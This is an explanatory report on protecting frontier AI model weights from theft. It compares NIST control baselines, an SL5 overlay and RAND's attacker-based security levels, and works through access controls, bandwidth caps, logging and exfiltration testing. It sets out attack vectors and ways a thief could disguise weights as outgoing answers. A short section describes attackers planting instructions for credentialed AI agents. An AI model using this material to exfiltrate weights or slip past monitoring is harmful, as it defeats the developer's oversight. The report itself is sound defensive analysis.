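One worry about an overlay for AI is that the companies it restricts are helping to write it. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 Standard, though they note that this does not mean either endorses all of it. Advisers with close ties to developers might also favor rules that their clients already meet.

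The SL5 Standard sets strict requirements that companies trying to save money would be unlikely to propose, such as an air gap, shielded buildings and a rule that no one enters the most sensitive areas alone. But it is lenient about who makes the decisions. A model is covered only if its developer designates it, so a company could adopt the full standard without applying it to any model. For a government's secure room, an official approves the building, and the government grants the clearances. Under the SL5 Standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, and the company's own vetting replaces the government clearance. FIPS 199 causes a similar problem by leaving developers to rate their own weights.

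Outsiders could take over these decisions without rewriting the controls. A regulator could define covered models by what they can do in tests and require an independent body to approve the buildings. Compliance regimes already enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, which RAND has studied to see how the US government and AI developers could strengthen security.

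Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. On that view, it should not leave the rules to a task force. But the government's own drafts are not obviously stricter. NIST assumes a moderate impact level and has said that organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them. So far the strictest overlay for weights has come from the group that includes the developers.

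RAND's SL3 list may require too little of the leading companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report in which two anonymous sources familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. If this second-hand claim is right, SL3 would require fairly modest changes at those two companies and would do more for developers whose security is further behind.

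The opposite complaint, that an overlay would demand too much of developers, applies most strongly to the SL5 Standard. A developer that followed it could not connect its main research network to the internet, and perhaps could not train across several sites. It would also need accelerators that do not yet exist, because current commercial chips do not meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks.

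RAND reached a similar conclusion about running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that a developer could build today with proven technology, but they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit general use.

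Supporters of the SL5 Standard can reply that developers do not have to apply it yet, that it covers only designated models, and that its strictest rules apply only inside the Weight Enclaves. The early expense is for preparations that take a long time and cannot be rushed later, such as persuading chip makers to add security features. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not show that a company would accept the loss of speed when the time came to switch, especially if its competitors did not.

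A developer could also use both overlays, applying SL5 to a model it keeps for internal research and SL3 to the models it serves to customers. The served models would then be protected against criminals and insiders but not against states. Whether that is enough depends on who would want to steal them and how hard they would try.

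## The case for starting from attackers instead of a catalog

The third view starts with who would want to steal the weights and how hard they would try. Its supporters argue that security depends on which attacks fail, and that a list of controls only measures how much work a developer has done. A developer could implement all 370 entries of the high baseline on its training cluster and still have the weights stolen because an engineer left a compressed copy on a research server that the assessors never examined.

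A thief needs only one route that works. Suppose that in a given year an intruder has a 1% chance of reaching the weights through a software flaw, a 1% chance of walking into the building, and a 40% chance of finding a poorly guarded spare copy. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60), or about 41%. Halving the risk from software flaws and break-ins barely changes that figure. Cutting the risk from the spare copy to 5% lowers it to about 7%, although the developer may complete far fewer controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) argues, without these numbers, that effort spent against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

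Sella Nevo, the report's first author, applied this reasoning to staff in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. If a chief executive gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten employees, the chance falls to about 18%. The 98% is Nevo's round number, and the calculation assumes that employees act independently. But the risk can remain even when a developer complies with the control on least privilege (AC-6), which allows all 50 employees to have access if they need it for their work.

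### How RAND built its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. It began by sorting attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that applies the method to research ideas, reprints the definitions.

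| Capacity | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
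| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

An insider has much less money and skill than the ten professionals in the same category, but starts with access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes about the same investment.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

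- running unauthorized code, for example through a flaw that the victim has not patched
- compromising credentials, for example by tricking someone into giving up a password
- undermining the access control system, for example through a hidden backdoor in a security product
- bypassing security altogether, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
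- unusual access to data or networks, such as reading a computer's radio emissions
- physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks, through a vendor or an outside software library
- human intelligence, such as bribery or placing a spy among job applicants

RAND included most of its attack vectors because they had been used in real attacks. It also included some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. Its examples of cheap attacks include a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full control of the device it is plugged into.

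The experts next estimated how likely each category of attacker is to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. If a vector targets a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company has that defense. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if stealing them requires other attacks. The scores also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and they reflect the most capable attacker in each category.

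Finally, RAND used the scores to help assign defenses to five Security Levels, one for each operational capacity. Suppose an attack has hypothetical scores of 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. Defenses against it would start at SL4, the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. If new evidence raised the OC3 score to 2, those defenses would move down to SL3, and every developer aiming for SL3 would have to add them. In RAND's table, eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer worried only about criminals and its own staff can skip defenses against those eight.

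Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND adjusted the levels after consulting the experts again, partly to make sure that a single failure would not expose the weights. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### From attackers back to the catalog

Other work on weight security now uses RAND's scale, and Thiergart and colleagues credit the 2024 report with the term SL5. But the report itself relies partly on the government's lists. RAND asks for the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent at SL3, compliance with FedRAMP High (the cloud program's version of the high baseline) at SL4, and protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence at SL5.

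FedRAMP High is one of many measures listed at SL4. Others include hardware that limits how fast data can leave, confidential computing (hardware isolation that protects data while a chip processes it), and teams that test the defenses by trying to steal the weights. By RAND's estimate, then, a developer needs considerably more than the high baseline to stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency.

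RAND's 2026 SL3 list moved closer to the catalog by taking its controls from SP 800-53, but RAND still tied them to particular attacks. Meanwhile, threat analysis has become common among standards writers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), the draft of SP 800-239, includes a threat analysis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training centers concentrate so much value that developers must plan for capable states and sophisticated insiders.

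### A data center designed around its attackers

An attacker-first developer can also design the whole building around the threat. RAND did this for the secure inference data center mentioned earlier, which only runs finished models. The design has three main elements:

- **Partitioning.** The facility consists of separate parts, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the others.
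- **One-way data diodes.** These devices pass data in a single direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a sensor at the other, so no change of software can make it send data back.
- **Formally verified protocols.** Engineers write the rules for exchanging data between parts as mathematical statements and prove that the design obeys them in every case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases that someone thought to try.

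RAND works out the design from the overall concept down to the circuits and keeps features to a minimum, since each extra feature is another thing to attack.

SP 800-53 has a control for one-way hardware, AC-4(7), although no baseline selects it. A developer that implements it will have a diode somewhere, but whether the diode prevents theft depends on where it sits and whether another connection bypasses it. Those are design decisions, and they require tracing a thief's path through the system, which a list of controls does not show. Suppose a diode guards the link that carries customers' requests into the facility. An intruder who takes over the machine that receives the requests cannot send the weights back along that link. The intruder has to use the link that carries answers out, so the developer knows to concentrate its checks there.

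The design also shows the limits that such security imposes. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. RAND's 2026 design avoids this problem by narrowing the task, so it does not help protect a training cluster where researchers change the code every day. RAND recommends that work on detailed designs and prototypes begin now, so the design is still supported by engineering arguments rather than by a working facility that has withstood an attack.

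### Functional, life-cycle and threat-based approaches

Computer security has long distinguished between working from a catalog and starting from attackers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three approaches to managing the risks of frontier AI in general, of which theft is only one.

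A functional approach starts from the activities an organization must perform, such as controlling access or responding to incidents. Ee and colleagues cite SP 800-53 as the kind of detailed catalog that AI safety lacks. Because general protections do not depend on predicting the attack, they can help against threats nobody foresaw. But the organization may struggle to decide what to do first or to tell which threats it has covered.

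A life-cycle approach assigns activities to each phase of development, from design to monitoring after release. It catches problems early but can leave out work that belongs to no single phase. A threat-based approach, which RAND's method resembles, starts from the techniques attackers use. It considers only deliberate attackers, so it would miss accidents.

Ee and colleagues advised developers to begin with the functional approach because it was the most detailed at the time, and to build up the other two alongside it. Their objection to threat-based work hardly applies to weight theft, which always involves an attacker. The advantage they see in general protections matters more. RAND itself assumes that attackers have methods unknown to security experts, and a list of 38 vectors cannot include those. Giving few people access and keeping good logs still provides some protection against those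 methods.

Another option is to start with the organization's goals and the losses it must avoid. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies this method, which comes from safety engineering, to an AI data center facing a hostile state. It classes both threat-first analysis and technical controls as tactics that come later. For weights, this would mean deciding early how connected the facility should be and whether people need to be inside it at all. Those decisions can remove a whole set of attacks before anyone chooses controls against them.

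### How far to trust the scores

A method that starts from attackers is only as good as our knowledge of which attacks fail. RAND describes its scores as a rough center of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human spies and the abilities of states.

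The experts also disagreed about the defenses. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. With opinions that far apart, a developer cannot learn much from an average about how well SL4 or SL5 would work.

RAND gives reasons to think its scores understate the danger. The public never hears of most state operations, and many skilled intruders stay hidden for years. Estimates based on the price of an attack can also mislead, because a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again.

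The scores also describe an average company with basic security. They do not show how much the high baseline would lower a thief's chances of success, which is what a developer choosing between the three views most needs to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly filled this gap for research ideas by asking experts to judge the strength of the defenses as well as the feasibility of the attacks, then looking for places where one exceeded the other. This makes better use of expert opinion, but the results still depend on it.

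A developer may also face more than one attempt, and a defense that looks strong against a single operation can be weak against an attacker who keeps trying. If ten independent operations in a year each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Nevo proposes a more direct test, in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These attacks would produce evidence that a survey of experts cannot. But a failed attack would show only that one team did not get in with the time and methods it had.

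The other weakness is that custom designs are hard to audit. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An assessor who checks SC-28 has a published procedure to follow, but one who checks a custom data center has to understand the whole design, including mathematical proofs that few auditors can read. A customer comparing two such buildings would have trouble telling which is safer. RAND created common security levels partly because companies that define their own requirements can end up with very different ideas of what is secure, and custom designs bring back some of that problem.

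### When a level turns into a policy

Some sceptics doubt formal levels altogether. They argue that the people who write them tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy, a set of rules about who may do what. A perfectly enforced policy can still be wrong. If the policy allows an interpretability researcher to read the weights, and a foreign agency bribes that researcher, the system will still grant access because the policy permits it.

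This objection applies to SP 800-53 at least as strongly as to RAND's scale. RAND includes bribery and approved access among its vectors, and it defines SL1 to SL4 by the attackers a system can likely stop. For SL5, it asks only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops the attackers. When a company has to demonstrate its level, the easiest evidence is the list of measures, so a developer that has completed the SL4 list will be tempted to announce that it is at SL4, whether or not it would stop an intelligence agency. The scale then measures effort, which was the original complaint about catalogs.

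Sceptics also expect companies to dilute the hardest requirements. They predict that a company will ask for the highest level, learn that this means cutting its network off from the world, refuse, and call a weaker arrangement equivalent. They see a hint of this in RAND's SL5 list, which calls for "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network," even though a completely isolated network would have no external connections to limit. RAND recognizes the difficulty and exempts production use from full isolation because it thinks serving models at SL5 needs further research.

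Attackers are still a reasonable place to start, because a developer that knows its policy may be wrong has more reason to ask what a bribed researcher could do. But the sceptics are right that a security level should count only as a goal until someone has tested the system against it.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement is easiest to see in the safeguards that each view would ask of the same developer.

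| | Baseline as it stands | Overlay (SL5 Standard) | Attackers first (RAND, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | People whose work requires it | Two people approve actions that the developer defines | Few people, through interfaces that make copying hard (SL3) |
| Logs | Developer chooses which events to record | Left to later editions | Hardware protects the logs (SL4) |
| Software changes | Developer reviews and tests them | Developer tests and signs code before it enters an enclave | As little outside code near the weights as possible (SL3) |
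| Weights in use | Encryption requirement covers stored data | Tamper protection for chips, encrypted links between them | Confidential computing, when available (SL4) |
| Suppliers | Developer assesses them | Chip makers add new security features | Only the developer or extremely reliable sources (SL5) |
| Proof | Assessor checks each control | Assessor checks controls with some values already set | Skilled teams try to steal the weights (SL4) |

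Moving across the table usually costs a developer more money and slows its researchers down. This is worthwhile only where a baseline control with sensible parameters would still fail to stop the thief. That may be true of encryption but not of access control, so each control family needs its own assessment.

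## Can access and network controls keep weights from leaving?

To steal weights over a network, a thief has to read the file and then copy it to a machine the developer does not control. SP 800-53 covers reading mainly in the access control (AC) and identification and authentication (IA) families, and the transfer mainly in AC-4 and SC-7. The high baseline's controls are fairly strict for people who read weights but looser for programs that do, and they do not limit how much data may leave.

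### People who read weights

Five controls do most of the work on reading:

- **AC-2 (account management).** The organization approves each account, reviews it from time to time and removes it when nobody needs it.
- **AC-3 (access enforcement).** The system blocks any access that the organization has not approved.
- **AC-5 (separation of duties).** The organization divides sensitive work so that no one person can do all of it.
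- **AC-6 (least privilege).** Each user, and each program acting for a user, gets only the access that the task requires.
- **IA-2 (user authentication).** Staff prove who they are before they log in, and the system ties the programs they start to that identity.

Suppose the developer of the example model employs 200 researchers. Most of them need to send the model text, read its answers and launch training runs. Under AC-6, they should get an interface for those tasks but no permission to open the 1-terabyte file. Perhaps ten researchers, such as those who study the model's internal workings, need programs that read the weights directly. Even they need only the results of calculations on the weights, not a copy on a laptop. In a table of controls for model weights, RAND similarly recommends role-based access and storage on secure servers instead of local devices.

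AC-2 (account management) matters most when people change jobs. Without it, a researcher who leaves the interpretability team in March might still be able to read the weights in June without anyone having approved it. IA-2 makes a stolen password less useful because all three baselines require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a hardware key. Only the high baseline includes IA-2(5), which requires people who share an account to log in individually before using it.

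AC-5 requires the developer to look for pairs of privileges that are dangerous together. A storage administrator can read the weights, and a network administrator can open a route to the internet. Someone with both jobs could copy the weights and send them out without help.

### Programs that read weights

People rarely open a weight file. If each of the example model's five hundred replicas restarts once a day, software loads the full weights 3,500 times a week. If five engineers each open the file by hand that week, software accounts for more than 99.8% of the reads.

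An intruder would often be better off taking over one of these programs than an employee's account. An intruder with a stolen password still has to get past the hardware key, and a 1-terabyte download to a laptop at three in the morning looks suspicious. A replica already has permission to read the weights, has no hardware key to present, and reads a terabyte as part of its normal work. It also holds the weights in memory, so an intruder who controls it may not need to access the storage system.

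A training job often runs with the permissions of the researcher who launched it, so any code inside the job can read whatever that researcher can read. Applying AC-6 properly means giving the job its own credential that covers only that run's checkpoints and expires when the run ends.

Least privilege is less effective for a replica, because a replica needs the full weights to answer requests. The developer can still limit the replica's account to reading one model, only from approved machines, with no permission to write. The program that receives customers' text could also run separately from the one that holds the weights, so that a flaw in the first does not immediately expose the weights.

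The high baseline explicitly requires little of this. None of NIST's baselines include IA-9 (authentication of services and applications), AC-6(8) (the privileges that software runs with), or IA-5(7) (a ban on unencrypted passwords and keys embedded in programs). AC-3 still applies to software, so an assessor can ask how the storage system recognizes a genuine replica. But a developer could answer that every replica presents the same long-lived key, and the baseline's IA controls don't clearly rule that out. Adding IA-9, with its blank filled in as "every service that can read model weights", would close much of the gap.

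### AI agents with credentials

AI agents are models that run commands and carry out multi-step tasks. Thiergart and colleagues expect covered models to write and run research experiments themselves, so some of the programs requesting access will be models.

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use a researcher's login. It then has all of that researcher's access, and the system records its actions under the researcher's name. A researcher who taps a hardware key in the morning may leave an agent logged in all day. Agents also read web pages, code and messages from outside the company, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material.

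The five controls can handle AI agents if the developer treats each agent as a separate account holder. Under AC-2, the agent gets its own account with a named human owner and an end date. Under AC-6, its credential covers only its current task, and few tasks require reading raw weights. AC-3 has to enforce those limits outside the agent, because telling a model to leave the weights alone does not enforce access. IA-2 covers the organization's users, so the developer would need IA-9 to authenticate the agent as a program.

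AC-5, separation of duties, is harder to apply to agents. An agent that writes a change should not approve it, but a second agent running the same model is a poor substitute for a second person because a planted instruction that fools one would probably fool the other.

AC-2(12), the monitoring of accounts for atypical use, also works less well for agents, because a new agent doesn't have the months of past behavior that an employee has to compare against. The developer would have to define normal behavior from the task, for example by deciding in advance which files the agent should need.

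### Two-person approval

AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two people to approve actions that the developer selects. Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one approver for any weight operation to be a custodian with the highest of their five staff sensitivity levels. They want technology to enforce the rule, for example through split knowledge, in which two people each hold part of a cryptographic key and neither can use it alone.

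A two-person rule reduces risk more when fewer people can give approval. In Nevo's example, 50 employees who were each 98% trustworthy gave a 64% chance of at least one leak. Under a two-person rule, a theft needs two dishonest people, and the chance that at least two of the 50 are dishonest is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 26%. For ten people, the chance of at least one dishonest person is about 18%, and the chance of at least two is about 1.6%. The rule therefore cuts the risk by a little more than half in the large group and by about nine-tenths in the small one.

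These figures assume that people become dishonest independently, which is optimistic if a foreign agency recruits people in pairs. They also assume that any two dishonest people would find each other and approve each other's requests, which is pessimistic. A developer can make such collusion less likely by rotating the approvers, as the catalog suggests.

The two-person rule suits actions that people take occasionally, such as copying a checkpoint out of storage or changing who can read it. It cannot cover every read, because no one could carefully review 3,500 loads a week. In practice, two people would approve the software and the account that loads the weights, and the replicas would then load them without further approval. An intruder inside a replica could therefore copy the weights without anyone's approval, so the developer has to stop the copy from leaving.

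### What the high baseline selects

The table shows which of these controls and enhancements NIST includes in the high baseline.

| Control | In the high baseline? | Enhancements included | Relevant items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, accounts | Yes | (1) to (5), (11) to (13) | (6), dynamic privilege management |
| AC-3, enforcement | Yes | None | (2), dual authorization; (11), restricting access to specific types of information |
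| AC-4, information flow | Yes | (4), encrypted information | (7), one-way flow |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Yes | None exist | None |
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | (1) to (3), (5), (7), (9), (10) | (8), privileges of running code |
| IA-2, user authentication | Yes | (1), (2), (5), (8), (12) | (13), out-of-band authentication |
| IA-9, service authentication | No | None | The whole control |
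| SC-7, boundary protection | Yes | (3) to (5), (7), (8), (18), (21) | (9), threatening outgoing traffic; (10), preventing exfiltration |

A developer that implements the high baseline exactly as written has to control its accounts and network boundary, but it does not have to require two people for any action on the weights or adopt the one enhancement named for preventing exfiltration.

### Where the data may go

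AC-4 governs where information can travel, regardless of who has access to it. The control leaves a blank for the organization to fill in with its flow policy, which the system then enforces. For weights, a sensible policy would let weight files move only between named storage systems and named clusters. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) instead fills the blank with a policy for incoming data, which holds all of it in a staging area until it passes screening. It covers outgoing weights under SC-7.

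SC-7 requires an organization to monitor and control traffic at its outer boundary and at important points inside, and to separate publicly accessible parts of a system from the internal network. The high baseline adds requirements to block all traffic not specifically allowed (SC-7(5)), route certain outgoing traffic through authenticated proxy servers (SC-7(8)), and isolate chosen components (SC-7(21)). A developer could use SC-7(21) to put the machines that hold weights on their own network, and Thiergart and colleagues use it to define their Weight Enclaves.

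These measures restrict where data can be sent, but a thief can use a permitted destination. The example model's replicas must send answers to customers, so an intruder who controls a replica could open a customer account and have the replica send pieces of the weight file to that account as if they were answers.

Filters that inspect outgoing data can catch a careless thief. AC-4(4) helps against one who encrypts the data, which would otherwise pass the filters unread. But a thief can also disguise the data, for example as ordinary text or as small variations in images. The size of the file is much harder to hide, since it is half a terabyte even at 4 bits per parameter.

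SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. Its discussion lists techniques such as watching for unusual traffic volumes and looking for hidden messages, but it does not mention a fixed cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues add a cap, enforced by hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave, that applies even if nobody notices the theft.

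The standard gives no number for the limit, which it lists as an open question. Developers are to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The standard explicitly assumes that a covered model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for different controls if it is not.

### How fast a terabyte can leave

The example model's file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that size by the link's speed gives the minimum time a thief would need to copy the file out.

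| Outbound limit | Full file (1 terabyte) | 4-bit copy (half a terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 250 kilobits per second | About a year | About six months |

At 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, a thief can copy the model in less than a day. To make a full copy take a year, the developer has to limit the total transfer rate to about 250 kilobits per second, 400 times slower.

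The developer should base the bandwidth limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. If the thief can shrink the weights inside the enclave, the limit that makes the theft take a year is closer to 125 kilobits per second for the example model. The developer also has to add up the limits on all outbound paths. If five sites each hold the weights and each allow 250 kilobits per second, a thief who controls all five can copy a different fifth of the file from each and finish in about 73 days.

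A year is only one possible target. If the developer expects the model to be outdated in six months, it could double the limit and the thief would still end up with an old model.

The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic, including logs and error messages. If each of the 2,500 chips in the serving fleet sent 100 bytes of monitoring data per second, this data alone would total 2 megabits per second, eight times the one-year limit. The developer would have to process it inside the protected area and send out only summaries.

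### Serving customers under a limit

Models produce text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English. If each of the five hundred replicas produces 2,000 tokens per second across all its customers, the fleet sends out about 4 megabytes (32 megabits) of text per second. These rates are illustrative, and a real service would send more because each message carries formatting and addressing data.

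A limit of 250 kilobits per second would allow less than 1% of that traffic. If the developer raised the limit to 32 megabits per second to let customers' answers through, a thief who filled the whole link could copy the weights in about three days. That would block every customer's answers, and somebody would notice. A thief who used only 1% of the link would need about 290 days.

For a busy service, then, the limit mainly forces a thief to choose between speed and stealth. The developer can make theft easier to detect by comparing the number of bytes that leave with the number of tokens the model has generated. Equipment outside the replicas has to do at least some of the counting, because an intruder who controls a replica can falsify its reports.

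A separate limit on each replica works much better than a single limit for the whole fleet. Each replica in this example needs only 64 kilobits per second for its text, and an intruder who controlled one replica limited to that rate would need about four years to send out the weights. But all five hundred replicas run the same software, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one may well let them into the rest.

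The limit on outgoing data also has to allow for growth. Ten times as many customers means ten times as much outgoing text, while the weights stay the same size. Prompts do not count toward the limit because they travel inward.

The one-way diodes in RAND's design for secure inference data centers restrict the direction of traffic but not its volume, so the facility's outgoing side would still need this kind of limit.

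Internal use fits under a limit much more easily. At 250 kilobits per second, the developer could send out nearly 700 million tokens a day, or almost 700,000 for each of 1,000 employees. Large numbers of AI agents could use that up. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing outbound traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, placing programs that need a lot of data inside the enclave, and sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out.

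### Training across several sites

Training one model at several sites is a much worse fit. In a common arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the weights, trains on different data and regularly sends the others an update for every parameter. At one byte per parameter, each update to the example model is 1 terabyte, as large as the model itself.

Exchanging updates once a day would need an outgoing link of about 93 megabits per second, which would also let a thief copy the weights in a day. Exchanging them every minute would need about 133 gigabits per second. If the link were slow enough that copying the weights took a year, the sites could exchange only one update a year.

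Compression would help, but probably not enough. If engineers shrank the updates a hundredfold without harming the model, the sites could exchange one about every three and a half days. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves, so people would have to carry the updates on drives, and the security of the weights would depend partly on those people.

A developer whose sites must exchange data constantly cannot rely on a low bandwidth limit between them. It can still limit the traffic that leaves the group of sites as a whole, but then it has to trust the encryption and physical protection of the links between the sites.

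### What developers have reported

Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for ASL-3, the level of safeguards it was activating for its more capable models. The controls include allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on staff computers, and two-party authorization for access to weights. The company singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting weights. These restrict the flow of data out of the environments where the weights are kept.

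This shows that a frontier developer can use both AC-3(2) and a form of SC-7(10) while running a business, although neither is in the high baseline. It does not show how much protection they provide. Limits of 100 megabits per second and 250 kilobits per second are both egress bandwidth controls, but only the second would make stealing the weights take months. The word "preliminary" suggests the company expected to tighten its limits.

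Anthropic's report on the same safeguards describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, and the company wrote that its initial implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect." Its policy at the time also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the scope of ASL-3. Two-party authorization makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop them.

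The anonymously sourced press report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 gives no details about individual safeguards, so a customer cannot use it to estimate how long it would take to move a full copy of the weights out of either company.

### A test of the whole path

The high baseline includes penetration testing by an independent team, CA-8(1). It leaves out the exfiltration tests in SC-7(10) and red team exercises, CA-8(2), in which testers imitate a real adversary. A developer could therefore meet the baseline with a test in which the team looks for ways into the network but never tries to take anything out.

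A better test would start inside the developer's network. The developer creates a 1-terabyte file of random numbers, which can't be compressed, and stores it exactly as it stores the real weights. A test team gets control of one serving replica and has two weeks to move as much of the file as possible to a computer outside the company. If the team gets 20 gigabytes out, a full copy would take about 700 days at that rate. If it gets 500 gigabytes out, an attacker could copy the real weights in a month, or a 4-bit version in half that time.

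The developer should run the test twice. In one run, the security staff respond as usual, and the developer records how much data left before anyone noticed. In the other, they do not intervene, because a hardware limit is supposed to hold when detection fails. The developer can check the access controls separately by having an engineer with legitimate access try to copy the file without a second approver, and having an AI agent try to read it with the credentials it has for ordinary work.

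Before testing, the developer should decide the minimum number of months a theft must take, so that it cannot adjust the target to fit the result. It also has to repeat the test when it opens a data center, adds an outgoing link or finds a way to compress the model further, since each of these shortens the time a thief needs.

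## Can audit logs reveal theft in a large GPU cluster?

A limit on outgoing data slows a theft, which helps only if someone notices before the theft is complete. SP 800-53 covers detection mainly in the audit and accountability (AU) family, along with SI-4 (system monitoring). According to FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, the family has 56 controls and enhancements, and the high baseline includes 25 of them.

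### What the high baseline requires

| Control | Moderate and high baselines | High baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event types | Choose which events to log | |
| AU-3, content of records | Record what happened, when, where, who did it and how it ended | |
| AU-12, generating records | Produce the records on the machines the developer names | Combine them into one trail with matching times |
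| AU-5, logging failures | Alert staff and take a chosen action | Warn when log storage is filling up; send some alerts in real time |
| AU-6, review | Review records at a chosen frequency and compare different logs | Compare them with other monitoring data and with records of who entered the building |
| AU-9, protecting logs | Block tampering and limit who manages logging | Store logs on separate machines and protect them cryptographically |
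| AU-10, non-repudiation | | Prove who performed certain chosen actions |
| AU-11, retention | Keep records for a chosen period | |
| SI-4, monitoring | Watch for attacks with automated tools, including in network traffic | Inspect some encrypted traffic and watch administrators more closely |

The developer chooses most of the values in this table. In its discussion of AU-2, NIST says that an organization may want to be able to log every file access but leave that feature off most of the time, because it can slow the system down. A developer could therefore meet AU-2 without recording any reads of its weights. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* sets a stricter value for AU-12, which requires every component that can produce audit records to do so, but the developer still chooses which events to log.

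### One checkpoint from training to serving

Suppose the developer trains the example model on 24,000 accelerators in 3,000 servers and saves a checkpoint every hour. If each accelerator holds an equal part of the 12-terabyte checkpoint, it saves a 500-megabyte piece, called a shard.

To save a checkpoint, each accelerator copies its part into its server's ordinary memory. The training job requests the checkpoint's key from a key service, the system that holds encryption keys. The servers then encrypt the parts and send them to storage, which records 24,000 new files.

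Later a chip fails. The scheduler logs the failure and restarts the job with a spare server in place of the broken one. The job requests the key again, and the storage system logs 24,000 reads within a few minutes.

When training ends, another job reads the last checkpoint, discards the running averages, rounds the weights and writes the 1-terabyte model as 500 shards of 2 gigabytes. Each of the 500 serving replicas then loads all 500 shards, which adds 250,000 reads to the storage log.

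| Layer | What it records | What its log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Which account read or wrote which shard, and from which server | What the program then did with the data |
| Key service | Which program asked for which key | How much data the program went on to read |
| Scheduler | Which job ran on which servers, and who launched it | Which files the job opened |
| Host (the server) | Which programs opened files and network connections | Anything that an intruder in control of the host deletes |
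| Accelerator | Load, temperature, memory use and errors | File names and users |

The storage log alone is not enough to distinguish a restart from a theft, since both appear as a rapid read of every shard. An analyst also needs the scheduler's log, to check whether a job failed just beforehand. Comparing the two logs requires accurate clocks, because if one server's clock is ten minutes slow, its reads can seem to come before the failure that explains them. AU-8 requires time stamps but lets the developer decide how precise they must be.

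### How much there is to log

Assume the training job fails three times a day, each replica restarts once a day, and the storage system writes three 1-kilobyte records whenever a program reads or writes a shard.

| Activity | Shards per day | Log records per day |
|---|---|---|
| Saving 24 checkpoints | 576,000 | 1,728,000 |
| Restarting the job three times | 72,000 | 216,000 |
| Loading 500 replicas | 250,000 | 750,000 |
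| Total | 898,000 | 2,694,000 |

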